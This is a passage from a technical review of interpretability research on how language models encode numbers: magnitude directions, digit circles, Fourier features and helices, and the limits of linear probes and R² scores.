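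Frontier models of 2025 made similar mistakes when adding long numbers without tools. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying from a column that adds up to 9 or failing to carry from one that adds up to 10. The paper calls these columns close carries. The chance of such an error seemed to be the same at each close carry, regardless of what happened at the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often shifted one of the two numbers sideways before adding.

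Tokenizers probably contribute to the shifts. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places and the Gemini models by one, and Bie and colleagues attribute the difference to how many digits go into a token. Singh and Strouse had earlier found that when the tokenizer grouped digits in threes from the left and the answer was longer than the numbers added, the model they tested always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first in the second token. These errors follow a digit pattern, but they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text and show little about the encoding inside a hidden state.

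Imprecise storage seems to cause some mistakes. According to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, how precisely a probe can read numbers from a model's input vectors explains a large part of the model's errors in elementary arithmetic. The probe is designed to detect waves rather than digits, so the finding supports the role of noise but does not favour the digit code.

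### Reading the digits with circular probes

Direct evidence for digits has to come from the hidden states. Levy and Geva gave the models each number up to 2,000 on its own and took the hidden state on its last token. For each digit position they fitted a circular probe, a matrix P with two rows that minimises

Σ ‖P·h − circle(t)‖²

over the training numbers, where h is the hidden state, t is the digit and circle(t) is its point on the circle. To read a digit from a new hidden state, they computed the angle of P·h and took the digit it corresponds to. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200, and a number counted as correct only if every digit was right.

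They did the same for other bases, with b points on the circle for base b. The scores below are averages over all layers from the third on. Earlier layers score poorly because the model hasn't yet combined the tokens of longer numbers.

| Base | Digits needed for numbers below 2,000 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
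| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Apart from bases 5 and 10, no base scored above 0.16. Bases 9 and 11 are the fairest comparison with base 10 because they also need four digits, so their probes have as many chances to misread one. In the best layer, the base-10 probes read every digit correctly for 96% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and for all of them in Mistral 7B. The Llama result is stronger evidence because of that model's tokenizer.

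The probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in their training data. For "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, they were 68.6% accurate in the best layer. The digits in the hidden state therefore don't just reflect the characters in the input, although English number words also follow base 10.

In base 2,000, a single circle has to represent the whole value, and the probes almost never read it correctly. This test is very strict because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart on the circle, so an error of just 1% of a turn puts the reading off by 20. The probes therefore fail to recover exact values from a large circle, as they do from a line, but this doesn't rule out that the models represent approximate size.

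Levy and Geva also plotted the hidden states of the numbers 0 to 999 in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B along the two directions of greatest variation. The numbers formed two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the rest, and increased clockwise along each. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that the model stores digits on circles, but a half circle that runs from smallest to largest could equally be a bent number line.

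### Why base 5 does fairly well

Levy and Geva note the high score for base 5 without explaining it. The score is probably high because 5 divides 10. The last base-5 digit of a number depends only on its last decimal digit, the last two depend only on the last two decimal digits, and so on. In base 9, even the last digit depends on every decimal digit, so a probe would have to combine them all.

Base 2 has the same advantage, since 2 also divides 10, but it needs 11 digits. A probe that read each digit correctly 85% of the time would get all 11 right only 17% of the time, close to the score for Llama 3 8B.

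However, a single circle for each decimal digit would not be enough for a linear probe to read base-5 digits. The digits 0 and 5 have the same remainder when divided by 5, so the probe has to send both to the same point. They lie directly opposite each other on the circle of ten digits, as do the other pairs that differ by 5. A linear map can send two opposite points to the same place only by sending both to the centre, so merging every pair would send all ten digits there and make them impossible to tell apart. The hidden states must therefore contain something besides Levy and Geva's circles, perhaps a circle of period 5 like the one in the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark.

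### Turning a digit by half a circle

Levy and Geva edited the digits to test whether the model uses them. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed the number's hidden state in layer 3. The edit reverses the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of one digit. This rotates the digit by half a circle, so editing the tens digit should change the answer to 325.

A plain reversal was evidently too weak, because they made the reversed part 19 times as large. Their assumption was that the model may store the number in several ways, so that one copy has to outweigh the others. They chose 19 as the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The results for all numbers from 0 to 999 were:

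| Digit edited | Exactly the intended number | "Close" to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A linear edit aimed at a specific number succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circular edit is clearly better, but part of the gap may come from tuning, because Levy and Geva don't describe a similar search for the best strength of the linear edit.

Even the circular edit produces the exact target at most 15% of the time. Levy and Geva compare this with a random baseline of 0.1%, the chance of picking the right number out of a thousand. That baseline is too low for judging whether the digits lie on a circle. If the edit merely erased the digit, and the model filled in a random one and kept the other two, it would still produce the exact target 10% of the time, only slightly less often than the real edit.

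The close results could help here, because a random digit would land on the target or next to it only three times in ten. But Levy and Geva give no baseline for them, and their figures don't fit their definition. They call a result close if it misses the target by less than one step in the edited digit. For the units digit, only the target meets that condition, yet they report 50% close and 15% exact, so they seem to have counted errors of one as close too.

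The edits are thus better evidence that each plane contains information about a particular digit than that the ten digits lie in order around a circle. They also test very little arithmetic, since adding 0 only requires the model to copy the number.

### Digit-by-digit circuits

*Modular Arithmetic* finds that the MLPs also handle the digits separately when the model calculates. It looks for groups of neurons, or circuits, that each deal with one digit position. To find them, it scores how well each neuron's activation separates the different additions at that position. A neuron in the units circuit should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both require 7 + 1 in the units column.

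It then tests the circuits with interchange interventions. The model first solves 347 + 231, which is 578. The units circuit then receives its activations from a run on 261 + 512, which is 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. These are the shares of 200 additions in which the model switched to exactly the predicted answer:

| Model | Units circuit | Tens circuit | Hundreds circuit |
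|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The model has to produce one particular digit from the other sum. A random digit would be correct one time in ten, and most of these rates are far higher. All three models write such answers as a single token, so the separation into digits can't come from writing the digits one at a time. The intervention also works for subtraction, with mostly different neurons.

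In Llama 3 8B, the circuits include an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, and the rates above use the best-performing of seven selection thresholds. None of the sums involved a carry, so the digits of the answer were independent of one another.

A further test replaced the units circuit's activations in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries one to the tens. The model's output mostly moved towards 572 rather than 582. The units digit changed without the carry, so the model probably works out carries elsewhere. This agrees with Wen and colleagues, who could read the column sum and the carry as separate signals.

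The interventions act on the last token of the prompt, after attention has moved information about both numbers there. They show how the model assembles its answer, but not how it stores 347 when it first processes that number. A units-digit circuit could take its input from a digit circle or from a periodic component that tracks the last digit.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

Multiplication produces a different pattern of mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right. Its wrong answers had 3,542 incorrect tens digits, and 92.7% of these had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit. Wrong digits chosen at random would match in parity about 44% of the time.

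When Qwen3.5-2B got a digit wrong, the error rarely changed it from even to odd or from odd to even. Noise on a circle of ten digits would produce the opposite pattern, because a digit that slips to its neighbour always changes parity. The model seems to store whether a digit is even separately from which digit it is, and to lose the second more easily. Bolton and colleagues connect this with periodic codes. But a component of period 2 for the whole number would not be enough, since 120 and 130 are both even while their tens digits, 2 and 3, differ in parity. The parity must belong to the individual digit, perhaps because Qwen models write one digit per token.

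The effect is much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama and Gemma got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been guessing. The carry account that Wen and colleagues developed for addition fits Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers worse than a constant does.

The pattern changes again in the highest columns of the longest products, where 64% of the wrong ten-thousands digits and 85% of the wrong hundred-thousands digits are off by exactly one, which looks more like a carrying error. Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B are also close in value to the true product, with an average error of 1.1%. Bolton and colleagues take this as consistent with a separate component for rough size. A magnitude direction would lead to small errors like these, but a digit code can too, because an error in the tens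 digit of a four-digit product changes the value by less than 10%, and usually by far less.

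## The case for periodic codes that carry both size and digits

Readings along a magnitude direction are too imprecise for exact addition, and separate digits don't directly measure approximate size. A periodic code can provide both size and digits. Its long-period components, together with one that grows steadily with the number, give the approximate size, and its short-period components give the last digit. Similarly, a clock's hour hand shows the approximate time and its minute hand shows the exact minute. On this view, a magnitude probe detects the slowly changing components and a digit probe detects the quickly changing ones, so each finds part of the same code.

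### Waves in the answers of GPT-2

The idea comes from *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which studied GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers. The researchers trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. A model's output matrix normally turns the last hidden state into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. The researchers also applied that matrix to earlier layers, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

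They then did the same for the output of each attention layer and MLP. For 15 + 93 = 108, most MLPs raised the scores of numbers near 108, but the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers.

A Fourier transform rewrites such a list of scores as a sum of waves. Among the short waves, only those with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were large. The five largest waves in the final scores were enough to identify 108 as the right answer. The long waves raise the scores of all numbers near 108, and the short waves determine which of those numbers scores highest.

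To test whether long and short waves do different jobs, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the model's activations, with the boundary at a period of about 10. Removing the long waves from the MLPs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78.4%, and the answers were off by less than 6. These errors are consistent with long waves carrying size and short waves carrying the last digit.

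The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text rather than on sums. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on the sums alone, it developed no waves and its answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained this way, but it reached 100% when given the token vectors of a model trained on text.

### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark turned these waves into a formula for the hidden state on a number. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. After GPT-J's first layer, the hidden states for the numbers up to 360 had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation was also close to a straight line in the number. The helix combines the two:

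h(n) = C·B(n)

B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)]

B(n) has nine entries, and each column of the matrix C gives one entry its direction and size in the hidden state. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight entries contribute. The choice of periods is partly a matter of judgement. The peak at period 2 vanishes when the analysis includes one more number, although later tests support using that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark distrust long-period peaks in general and chose a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

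To find C, they reduced the hidden states to 100 principal components, fitted the coefficients by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full hidden state. The columns of C are nearly perpendicular, except those for the line and the sine of period 100, which overlap. The circles also grow roughly with their period, which brings neighbouring numbers closer together than they would be on circles of equal size. On equal circles, 375 would be closer to 325 than to 374.

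They tested whether the model relies on the helix by patching: they ran GPT-J on a sum a′ + b, replaced the hidden state on a′ with the helix's prediction for another number a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose:

effect = logit(a + b) after patching − logit(a + b) before patching

They compared the helix with four alternatives: the real hidden state for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial in a with nine terms. The polynomial is in effect a bent number line with as many adjustable coefficients as the helix. They also fitted the helix on five other tasks. These are the effects in the best layer:

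| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 |

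On addition problems, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the real hidden state, while the polynomial reproduces only 37%. The two do equally well on division by 5, perhaps because that task depends mostly on a number's rough size. The principal components do better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's hidden states contain some information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

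Leaving out the line makes little difference for numbers below 100, but the circle of period 100 doesn't repeat in that range, so this result doesn't show whether the line is needed for larger numbers.

A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%, and a helix fitted with the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's success isn't just due to its flexibility. But the formula covers only numbers below 100. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers lie in a different region of the hidden state, so the fitted helix can't be extended to 375 without further work.

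### Adding two helices

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The rule for cosines is

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and there is a similar rule for sines. A model that holds the sines and cosines of two numbers can therefore compute those of their sum by multiplying and adding.

In the sum 57 + 68, the two numbers lie at 252 and 288 degrees on the circle of period 10. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of the last digit 5. On the circle of period 100, the numbers lie at 205.2 and 244.8 degrees, which add up to 450. That is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 25. The numbers' positions on the line add up to 125, which rules out 25 as the answer.

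This method needs no carrying because the angle on the circle of period 100 includes the units from the start. On separate digit circles, the tens digits 5 and 6 add up to 11, which gives a tens digit of 1, and the model has to change it to 2 because the units digits add up to more than 9.

The method also tolerates errors. The line has to be accurate only to within 50, and the circle of period 100 only to within 18 degrees, or five units, because the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. A line alone would have to be much more accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

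If the angle on the circle of period 100 is off by more than 18 degrees, the nearest number with the right last digit is 10 away from the correct answer. GPT-J's mistakes fit this: 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Missed carries could also make an answer 10 too low, but those mistakes should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and they were not. The mistakes are therefore evidence against the carry explanation in GPT-J, but they don't favour smooth circles over stepped ones, because separate digit circles with noise would produce the same errors.

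In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, though they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines. Whether models calculate this way is a separate question from how they store numbers.

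### How the helix contains the digits

Three of the helix's four circles, those with periods 2, 5 and 10, depend only on the units digit, each in a different way. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes how these periods fit together in a model trained to multiply. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, and the two pentagons lie parallel, like the ends of a prism. The period-2 component separates the pentagons, and the period-5 and period-10 components place the digits around them.

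The tens digit is less straightforward. Write t for the tens digit and u for the units digit. On a tens-digit circle, a number lies at 36t degrees. On the circle of period 100, it lies at

3.6 × (10t + u) = 36t + 3.6u degrees

A number's angle on the tens-digit circle differs from its angle on the circle of period 100 by 3.6u degrees, where u is the units digit. For 375, the two angles are 252 and 270 degrees. The gap is largest when the units digit is 9, at 32.4 degrees.

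Much of this gap makes no difference to a linear probe, because a probe can rotate the whole circle. Rotating it by the average gap of 16.2 degrees puts every number within 16.2 degrees of the correct position for its tens digit. For whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, the correlation between the two circles is then the average of cos(3.6u − 16.2) over the ten units digits u, with the angle in degrees. This average is 0.984, and its square is 0.968, so each circle accounts for about 97% of the variance of the other.

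A probe like Levy and Geva's would read every tens digit correctly from a noiseless smooth circle, because the largest remaining error is 16.2 degrees and a digit can still be read if it is off by less than 18. It would also read every hundreds digit correctly from a noiseless circle of period 1,000, but there the largest remaining error is 17.8 degrees, which leaves almost no room for noise. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, a code designed to use this relation between circles and digits. FoNE represents a whole number in one token with base-10 sines and cosines, and a model reads the answer from it digit by digit.

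A step across a multiple of ten, such as 379 to 380, is 36 degrees on the tens-digit circle but only 3.6 degrees on the circle of period 100. To tell the two circles apart, a researcher could fit the plane that best predicts the tens digit and compare steps across a multiple of ten with other steps. The 36-degree jumps would also add weak components to a Fourier transform, at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1.

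In the closest existing experiment, a continuity test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 to GPT-J's hidden states for all numbers below 100 that do not end in 3, then looked at where the omitted numbers fell. Each landed roughly where a smooth curve would put it, with 93 between 89 and 95. A circle encoding only the tens digit would put 93 and 95 at the same point, so the result favours a smooth curve. It isn't decisive, because the helix also has a linear component, which could separate numbers that share a tens digit, and because the researchers judged the positions from a plot without measuring the steps at multiples of ten.

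### The same waves in other models

Most of these experiments used bare sums. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, looked for periodic codes in ordinary writing. They took hidden states from six models of the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, on numbers in recipes, legal dates, word problems and medical codes. Their probe gives every whole number r from 0 to 999 the score

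score(r) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·h) · aⱼ · sin(fⱼr + φⱼ)

and picks the number with the highest score. The probe learns the directions wⱼ as well as each wave's frequency fⱼ, size aⱼ and starting point φⱼ. An earlier probe, from *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used waves with fixed frequencies and read only the models' input vectors.

On numbers it was not fitted to, the new probe identified the exact number more than 80% of the time in almost every layer except the first and last. A probe fitted to all layers but one could also read numbers from the remaining layer almost perfectly, except when that layer was the first or last. The models therefore seem to use the same code in most layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to ordinary text also worked on sums, but probes fitted to sums did poorly on ordinary text. Results from bare sums may therefore apply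 less to ordinary text than they seem to.

When a number spans several tokens, the hidden state on the last token also contains the earlier parts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe read the part just before the last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

The probe's accuracy shows that the hidden states hold the exact number in a form that a wave-based probe can recover, which is more than the logarithmic probes found. It does not show what shape the code has, because a sum of enough waves can reproduce any pattern over the numbers from 0 to 999, including circles that jump from digit to digit.

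Štefánik and colleagues also compared the input vectors of eight models and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies for numbers. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, but random tokens agreed much less at that count.

The pattern may extend beyond written numbers. The probe recovered 11 of the 12 months in every model despite having so few examples to fit, though it did worse on the words from "one" to "ten". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits a helix to Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the number of characters so far in a line of text, and treats the helix as a reasonable approximation to the model's own curve.

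Cacioli objects that digits play a small part compared with size. In his measurements, the logarithm of a number accounts for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances between hidden states, and digit structure for only 8 to 15%. But he measured digit structure by how many digits a number has, not which digits they are. His test numbers also make short periods hard to detect, because all of those above 9 except 15 are multiples of 10. He planned to look for periodic components only if size fitted the distances badly, which it never did. His result shows that size is prominent, which would also be true of a helix with a large long-period component, but it hardly tests for short-period components.

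### Waves that a probe cannot use

A peak in the Fourier transform is weaker evidence of learned arithmetic structure than it looks. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, in word vectors that predate large language models, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The group includes the researchers who wrote the 2024 study of GPT-2, and it now considers it unreliable to infer such structure from peaks.

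Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of convergence. A model shows spectral convergence if its number vectors have the usual peaks. It shows geometric convergence if a linear probe can also sort the numbers by their remainder, such as their last digit.

The first does not imply the second. Suppose that we group the numbers by last digit and average the vectors in each group. The strength of the waves of period 10 and its fractions, such as 5 and 2, depends only on how far apart these averages lie. If they coincide, a linear probe can't do better than chance. But the averages can lie far apart while the groups themselves overlap. Fu and colleagues show this with a code on a single line:

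e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n ÷ 10, rounded down)

The distance between the group averages depends only on A. If B is very small, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten clumps, one for each last digit, and a probe can separate them. If B is more than nine times A, the numbers lie in their usual order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear classifier can cut the line into only ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% of the last digits right. With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is n, so no linear probe can read the last digit from a plain number line, however precise the line is.

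Trained networks can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same ten billion tokens of web text. They scored each probe by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of possible remainders, so that 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. For the last digit, a transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 85.4%. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger wave of period 10 but scored close to 0. Its periodic signal lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differed widely. Adding residual connections, the running sum that carries each layer's input forward, raised the LSTM's score to 39%. Two newer designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80%, and changing the training algorithm shifted the scores by up to 13 points.

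The transformer's score for the remainder after division by 5 was only 63.5%, although the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe cannot read this remainder from a circle of period 10 without a component of period 5, and the same is true of the base-5 digits in Levy and Geva's test.

### What in the training produces readable digits

To find out what the transformer learns from, Fu and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from its training. The peaks survived every change, but the probe's score for the last digit did not:

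| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Each number can interact with at most seven others | 77.2% |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Numbers cannot interact with one another | 45.0% |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged for runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number exchanged for a random one, with the overall frequencies kept | about 0% |

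How often each number appears in text is enough to produce the peaks. Readable digits also require the words around a number and the other numbers near it, and neither alone gives the full score. The finding that eight models share their strongest frequencies is therefore weaker evidence than the probes' success on new numbers, because models trained on similar text could share those frequencies without having learned much about numbers.

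Training on addition can also produce readable digits, but only if the tokenizer splits the numbers. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When sums stayed below 1,000, so that every number was a single token, the probes stayed near chance. This is probably because the last token of a long sum wraps around, as on a circle, so 999 + 1 ends in 000. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around, so the model can solve it in other ways. This may also explain why the GPT-2 models trained only on single-token sums developed no waves.

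The periods depend on the number system. In models that learned addition in base 15, probes could read a number's remainders for 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 found in base 10. In base 16, the probes found no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2.

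Finally, they probed eight existing models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. In all eight, they could read a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the token vectors. They also tested seven of the models on numbers up to 999,999 and could read the last two digits from the hidden state on the final token, with scores of at least 96%.

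Scores for other remainders vary much more between models. The score for division by 3 is at chance in GPT-2 but 99.8% in Llama 3 8B. Only DeepSeek-V3 does well for division by 7, with 84.4%, and it reaches 92.0% for division by 9. No single decimal digit or helix period determines these remainders, so the largest models probably store components that neither the digit code nor the helix includes.

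## What probes and distance measures can establish

Researchers have used linear probes to read rough magnitudes, single digits and remainders from the hidden states of Llama 3 models. All of these readings can be correct at once, so the dispute is partly about what a successful probe proves. This question matters most for the magnitude direction, because much of the evidence for it is that probes predict a number, a year or a latitude with a high R².

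### The errors behind a high R²

A probe can make large errors and still reach a high R² when the labels cover a wide range. Whole numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 999 have a variance of

(1000² − 1) / 12 ≈ 83,333

and so a standard deviation of about 289. If a probe reaches an R² of 0.99, its squared errors average 1% of that variance, or 833. Its typical error is the square root of this, about 29, so it will often read 375 as something like 346 or 404. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the reading gives the exact number only 1.4% of the time. For rounding to work 95% of the time, R² would have to be about 0.9999992.

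A score of 0.99 shows that the hidden state contains a number's approximate size, but it is no evidence that the state also contains the last digit. Zhu and colleagues could therefore obtain almost perfect scores even though fewer than half of their readings came within 1% of the true number.

### A perfect score without a number line

Suppose that a model gave every number from 0 to 999 its own dimension, so that h(375) had a 1 in entry 375 and 0 everywhere else. This is a place code with extremely narrow units. It contains no trace of order, since any two numbers are the same distance apart. Yet a linear probe with the weight i − 499.5 on entry i and the constant 499.5 would read

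w·h(n) + b = (n − 499.5) + 499.5 = n

for every number, and its R² would be 1. The order comes entirely from the weights. This is the objection about country membership again, with every number in a country of its own. The same probe could be fitted just as well to random labels.

Positions along w rise with n, so one could still call it a magnitude direction. But this code varies equally in 999 perpendicular directions, so w accounts for only 1/999 of the variance. Moving a hidden state along w also doesn't turn one number into another. The smallest push that raises the probe's reading from 375 to 376 changes no entry by more than 0.000006 and leaves the 1 in entry 375. Something similar may have happened when Zhu and colleagues raised their probe's reading and Mistral 7B still gave its old answer.

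*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis usually combines: that models represent features linearly, and that a linear map can recover them. It leaves open when a linear map can recover a feature that the model does not represent linearly. The quantity n in the code above is one such feature.

One way to check a probe is to train it on shuffled labels. If it does equally well on them, it has so much freedom that its score means little. Cacioli acknowledges this problem in his own study, where a probe with 4,096 weights fitted 26 numbers perfectly at every layer. A second check is to leave some numbers out of the fitting altogether, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries. Testing on new sentences is not enough if they contain the same numbers.

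However, a place code with broad, overlapping units passes both checks. Take the one from the example of 375, with units at every multiple of 25 and a width of 25. If the probe multiplies each unit's response by the unit's preferred value cᵢ, the sum is

Σᵢ cᵢ·rᵢ(n) ≈ 2.507·n

everywhere except near the ends of the scale. One set of weights therefore reads every number, including those left out of the fitting. Success on new numbers shows that the encoding is smooth, but not that it is straight.

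*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested 1,620 candidate cases of arithmetic concepts in three models and decoded 89% of them. The subspaces for most pairs of concepts were closer together than expected by chance, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits. The paper concludes that accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) infers from R² scores near 1 that the model linearly encodes two numbers in a sequence problem. A control probe for one of the numbers, fitted at a different token, had a negative R². The control supports the paper's claim about where the model stores that number, but it doesn't establish the shape of the encoding.

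### The most a probe can read from circles

A high R² can still rule out a hidden state that contains only digit circles. No linear probe could read the number's value well from those circles alone, because a circle returns to its starting point while the number keeps increasing.

Take a single digit d, drawn evenly from 0 to 9. Its variance is 8.25. The best linear reading of d from its position on the circle is

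4.5 + 3.236·cos(36d + 108), with the angle in degrees

This gives 3.5 for the digit 0, 1.3 for 2, 7.7 for 7 and 5.5 for 9. The variance of these readings across all ten digits is 3.236²/2 = 5.236, which is 63.5% of 8.25, the variance of the digits themselves. A three-digit number is the sum of its digits weighted by 100, 10 and 1. When the numbers are evenly distributed from 0 to 999, the digits are independent, so the same 63.5% applies to the whole number.

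Adding circles of periods 5 and 2 for each digit captures a further 1.447 and 0.25 of the 8.25, which raises the maximum to 84%. The same method gives a maximum for periodic codes:

| What the hidden state contains | Highest R² for the value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One circle for each digit | 0.635 | 174 |
| Circles of periods 10, 5 and 2 for each digit | 0.840 | 115 |
| Circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 for the whole number | 0.006 | 288 |
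| The same, with another of period 1,000 | 0.614 | 179 |
| A separate direction for each value of each digit | 1 | 0 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix includes the circles in the third row. These circles add almost nothing to a linear probe's estimate of size over this range, so a high score would have to come from the line or from a circle with a longer period.

If a probe scores above 0.635 on such numbers, the hidden states must contain more than Levy and Geva's circles, but the extra structure need not be a line. The table's last row is still a digit code, and it allows a perfect score because the probe can give the direction for a 3 in the hundreds place a weight of 300, the direction for a 7 in the tens place a weight of 70, and so on. The limits apply only when the numbers are drawn evenly and the probe predicts the value itself, so they do not apply to the scores of Zhu and colleagues,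 who predicted the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits.

A restricted probe gives more information about shape. A ten-way linear classifier for the last digit can use up to nine dimensions, while a circular probe has only two. Fu and colleagues fitted circular probes to the token vectors of two models they had trained on addition. The probe predicted the last digit with 84% accuracy in the model trained on nine-digit numbers, but only 11%, about chance, in the one trained on three-digit numbers. The 84% accuracy is direct evidence for a circle, which a ten-way classifier could not provide.

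### Counting characters on a curve

The place codes above are invented examples, but Gurnee and colleagues found a real one in a study first published in October 2025. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a linear probe scores very well on the number of characters so far in a line of text, although that quantity lies on a curve.

Many documents, such as old emails and source code, have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to compute how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit. Tokens vary in length, and the input doesn't include their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones for maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks in the right places.

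A linear probe fitted after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts ran evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters. A probe that instead chose among the 150 possible counts had an error of the same size.

To see the shape of the encoding, the researchers averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each count and computed the principal components of the 150 averages. It took six components to account for 95% of the variance, whereas a straight line would need only one. The averages form a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The linear probe can still succeed because it can weight the dimensions so that the bends largely cancel out.

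Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to store the width only on the line breaks. A dictionary of ten million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, helped them.

Ten of these latents respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap, so two latents are active for most counts. The ranges widen as the count grows, as they do for neurons in animal brains that respond to number. When the researchers rebuilt the hidden states from these ten latents alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

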